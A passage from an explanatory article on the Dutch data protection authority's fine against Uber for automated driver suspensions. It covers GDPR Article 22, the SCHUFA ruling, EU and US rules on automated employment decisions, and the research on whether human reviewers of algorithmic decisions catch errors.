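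The Dutch authority objected that nobody had assessed these cases before the software blocked the accounts, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It worked on the case with the French regulator, CNIL, which had received a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" and explains that the decisions significantly affected drivers because they could not earn money on Uber while their accounts were blocked.

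Both grounds for deactivation can easily produce mistakes. A detour may look like fraud until somebody finds that roadworks had blocked the usual route. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, the roadworks are a fact that other people can check.

Ratings are also partly luck. Suppose a platform deactivates drivers whose average falls below 4.6 stars, and a driver's true average is 4.7, with a standard deviation of 0.9 per trip. The driver has about a 13% chance of falling below the cut-off over 100 trips, compared with less than 1% over 500 trips, so new drivers are at much greater risk. If the platform kept the unlucky ones, about 87% of them would score above 4.6 on their next 100 trips. But a deactivated driver gets no new ratings that could correct the mistake.

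Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Sterling, Uber said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. This contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings, but not its finding that software alone imposed temporary suspensions. Even a week without income could badly affect a driver who depends on Uber. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes Uber as calling the practices "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

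Uber considers the fine disproportionate partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out fraud suspensions, and the authority has not published a total. The low number also weakens Uber's position in one respect, because a person could easily have reviewed about ten cases a month. European regulators set these fines partly by company size. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

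### What Article 22 restricts

The fine rests mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still score drivers and close their accounts, but the article applies when software alone makes a decision with serious consequences. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Choosing the next video in a feed would not normally count.

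Although the article is worded as a "right", European regulators interpret it in their guidelines as a general prohibition that protects drivers whether or not they object (Zwenne, 2022). This matters because many people wouldn't know to object. In a Dutch survey cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

Article 22 has exceptions that allow software to decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A company can comply by having a person make the original decision or, if an exception applies, by letting software decide and having a person reconsider the case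 on request.

The contract exception probably did not cover the rating cases, even though Uber's drivers had a contract with the company. Under the regulators' guidelines, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well, and human review of ten rating cases a month probably would have. Temporary fraud suspensions are harder to judge, since there may be many more of them and some may be urgent.

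The exception may become easier to use, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the new text would let a company decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision. Uber's ten cases a month would then be a much weaker argument against letting it use the exception.

### When a score counts as the decision

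A company could try to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

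The court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the applicant could not hold the bureau to Article 22, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. SafeRent made much the same argument as SCHUFA, telling an American court that landlords, not its tenant score, made the final decision. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), also reads Article 22 broadly, writing in general advice that the term "decision" does little to narrow the article's scope.

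The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a low score. But a high rate of agreement does not prove that the staff did nothing. If 98% of fraud flags are correct, a perfect reviewer will agree with 98% of them, and a reviewer who approves every flag will agree with 100%. Those rates are too close to tell the two reviewers apart, so a court has to examine what the reviewer did.

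In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that Uber never spoke to the drivers and failed to show that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Eurofound, an EU agency, also reports that the court rejected Uber's argument that it had a human in the loop. A company that claims to review decisions therefore needs records of what its reviewers looked at and why they agreed with the system.

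### Newer rules in Europe

IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) points out that the EU's Platform Work Directive also limits automated deactivation. The directive is stricter than Article 22 for drivers because it requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. A platform must also answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Under these rules, Uber could not defend an automatic suspension by saying it was brief.

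The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. It treats AI used for hiring, managing workers and scoring people's credit as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying too much on the output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not generally require a person to decide each case. An employer could meet its oversight duties by having staff monitor thousands of automated rejections, though it would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

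The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The European Data Protection Board has planned an action on recruitment for 2027 under existing privacy rules.

### California and Colorado

California passed a narrower law on 30 September 2026, which applies from 1 July 2027 (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer who relies primarily on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee must tell the employee so in writing afterwards, and must describe the employee's data on request. Only public authorities can enforce these duties, and the penalty is $500 per violation.

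According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the law also requires a human reviewer to corroborate the system's output with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, the employee's work or an interview with a witness. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier version was more demanding and required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation".

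The law would probably not have helped drivers like those in the Uber case. Late amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed the word "deactivation", and California law generally treats app-based drivers as independent contractors. Another California Legislature analysis describes an early version that barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input to employment decisions. That rule would have addressed unlucky ratings without depending on a reviewer to notice them.

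Corroboration is also a weak test if supporting evidence is easy to find. Suppose a system flags 100 employees for dismissal, 20 of them by mistake. A human reviewer finds something in the file to support 95% of the correct flags and 60% of the mistaken ones, because most people have had a late arrival or a critical review at some point. The reviewer stops eight of the mistaken dismissals but approves the other 12. Asking the reviewer to also look for evidence against each flag would probably stop more.

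On 6 October 2026, Colorado's Department of Law issued an interim draft of rules on disclosure, correction and reconsideration under the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the draft by Kerry Thornhill, a master's student. Thornhill argues that telling rejected applicants that an employer considered their "employment information" gives them nothing to investigate. If the employer says that it recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, an applicant can check the record or argue that an earlier job should have counted.

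Thornhill also asks for protection from avoidable harm while a review is under way. For a suspended driver, this could be as important as the review itself, because a driver who wins after two months has still missed two months of income.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

Supporters of human review expect it to catch mistakes, such as a fraud flag caused by roadworks. Many also think that before people lose their livelihood, they deserve to explain themselves to someone who can understand. TaxiPoint's *Uber fined nearly €825million over automated driver account blocking* reports that Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said a human being should have looked at Uber's decisions first. The argument that people deserve to explain themselves would apply even if the reviewer rarely changed the outcome. But it requires the reviewer to listen, and the drivers in the 2023 case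 never got a conversation.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, doubts that human review usually works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. Requiring oversight can make matters worse, because officials feel safe adopting an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, and can blame the human reviewer when the algorithm fails.

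Amazon has used the mere possibility of human review as a defence. SmarterArticles describes a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer said that its system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". When criticised, Amazon said that supervisors could override the process. It dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year at one Baltimore warehouse, which had about 2,500 full-time staff. Supervisors' ability to override the system doesn't show how many of those cases they examined.

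Green is right that a human signature can give false comfort, and most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. But staff at the Allegheny hotline were good at spotting scores that were too low because of missing records. Review seems to work better when reviewers can check a fact than when they have to predict better than the algorithm from the same information. Uber's fraud flags mostly involve questions of fact, such as where the car went and whether the road was open. Predicting whether a driver with a 4.5 average will do better next month is harder, and a platform could judge that more reliably by requiring more trips before it acts.

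Green doesn't want to leave decisions to software alone. Under Green's proposal, a public agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review and reject the plan. This moves the burden from the person at the end of the process to the organisation that designed it. Private companies would need a different approval process, but a regulator could still ask a platform for test results before allowing it to use automatic flags that put people's accounts at risk.

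Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person without saying what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, take over when the system fails, explain a decision, treat someone with dignity, or slow things down. These roles have different requirements. A reviewer who corrects fraud flags needs route data and some knowledge of how drivers work, while one who hears drivers out needs time and patience. A delay could be useful even if the reviewer had no special skill.

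By this standard, Article 22 is rather vague. It lets people state their view and contest a decision, but doesn't specify how the reviewer should reach a conclusion. California's law defines the task more clearly, but looking for corroboration makes the reviewer responsible only for finding errors, and the law doesn't guarantee the employee a hearing.

### Time, information and authority

A reviewer who gets 200 fraud flags in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. If checking the route and phoning the driver takes 12 minutes, the reviewer can handle only 40 flags properly. The platform would need either five reviewers or fewer flags, which it could get by ignoring small detours, for example. Giving the one reviewer more training would not solve the problem. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete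 for their attention, and that training and instructions do not prevent them from relying on it too much.

Reviewers also need information that the software did not use, or used badly. The route, the traffic reports and the driver's explanation may reveal a mistake that a reviewer could only guess at from a fraud score alone. Drivers need to know the specific accusation to explain what happened, so a company that hides its reasons from them also makes its reviewers less effective.

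A reviewer's authority depends partly on what happens to reviewers who disagree with the algorithm. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance says that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. A reviewer may formally have this power but avoid using it if a manager asks for a written explanation of every reversal and never of an approval. The Platform Work Directive is meant to prevent this by protecting overseers from dismissal or other penalties for doing their job.

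A platform could test its reviewers by adding cases it knows the software flagged wrongly, much as the "la Caixa" Foundation put unflagged proposals into its evaluators' pile. A reviewer who approves every flag would miss all of ten planted errors, which a reviewer who catches half of all mistakes would do only about once in 1,000 tests. The test would give a regulator better evidence than the override rate, provided the planted cases looked like real ones and no driver stayed suspended because of it.

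### Whether these rights lead to exploration

These laws mainly protect people from decisions that have already gone against them or that software is about to make. None of them generally requires an organisation to accept an unusual case to see how it turns out. In Thornhill's example, a reviewer could confirm that the applicant has four months of experience, apply the twelve-month criterion correctly, and reject the applicant again. The employer may never have hired anyone with less than a year's experience, and so not know whether the criterion makes sense. The rejection still wouldn't breach Article 22 if a person made the decision with proper care.

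Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to dealing with this problem. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data the system later learns from. They could do so by accepting some exploratory cases, but the article doesn't require that, and they might instead adjust the data or stop the system from learning. The duty wouldn't apply to a system that stays fixed, even though it would keep rejecting the same kinds of people.

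Successful challenges can produce some of the missing information by accident, because drivers whose accounts Uber restores get new passengers and new ratings. This resembles Copus and colleagues' proposal to let people override denials so that an algorithm can learn from the results. However, drivers who challenge a decision probably differ from those who do not. They are more likely to know the law, write well or have a union's help, and the reviewer then reinstates only those with the most convincing cases. If 100 of 1,000 deactivated drivers appeal and 30 win, the platform will learn little from those 30 about the other 970.

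A platform could test its rating cut-off by giving a random fifth of drivers with low ratings another 100 trips, excluding anyone with a safety complaint. Based on Uber's 2021 numbers, that would be about 25 drivers a year in Europe. If 20 of them recovered, the estimated recovery rate would be 80%, with a standard error of about eight percentage points, and the platform would have good reason to think the cut-off was too strict. The other drivers would keep their right to a review and could cite that result when they asked for one.
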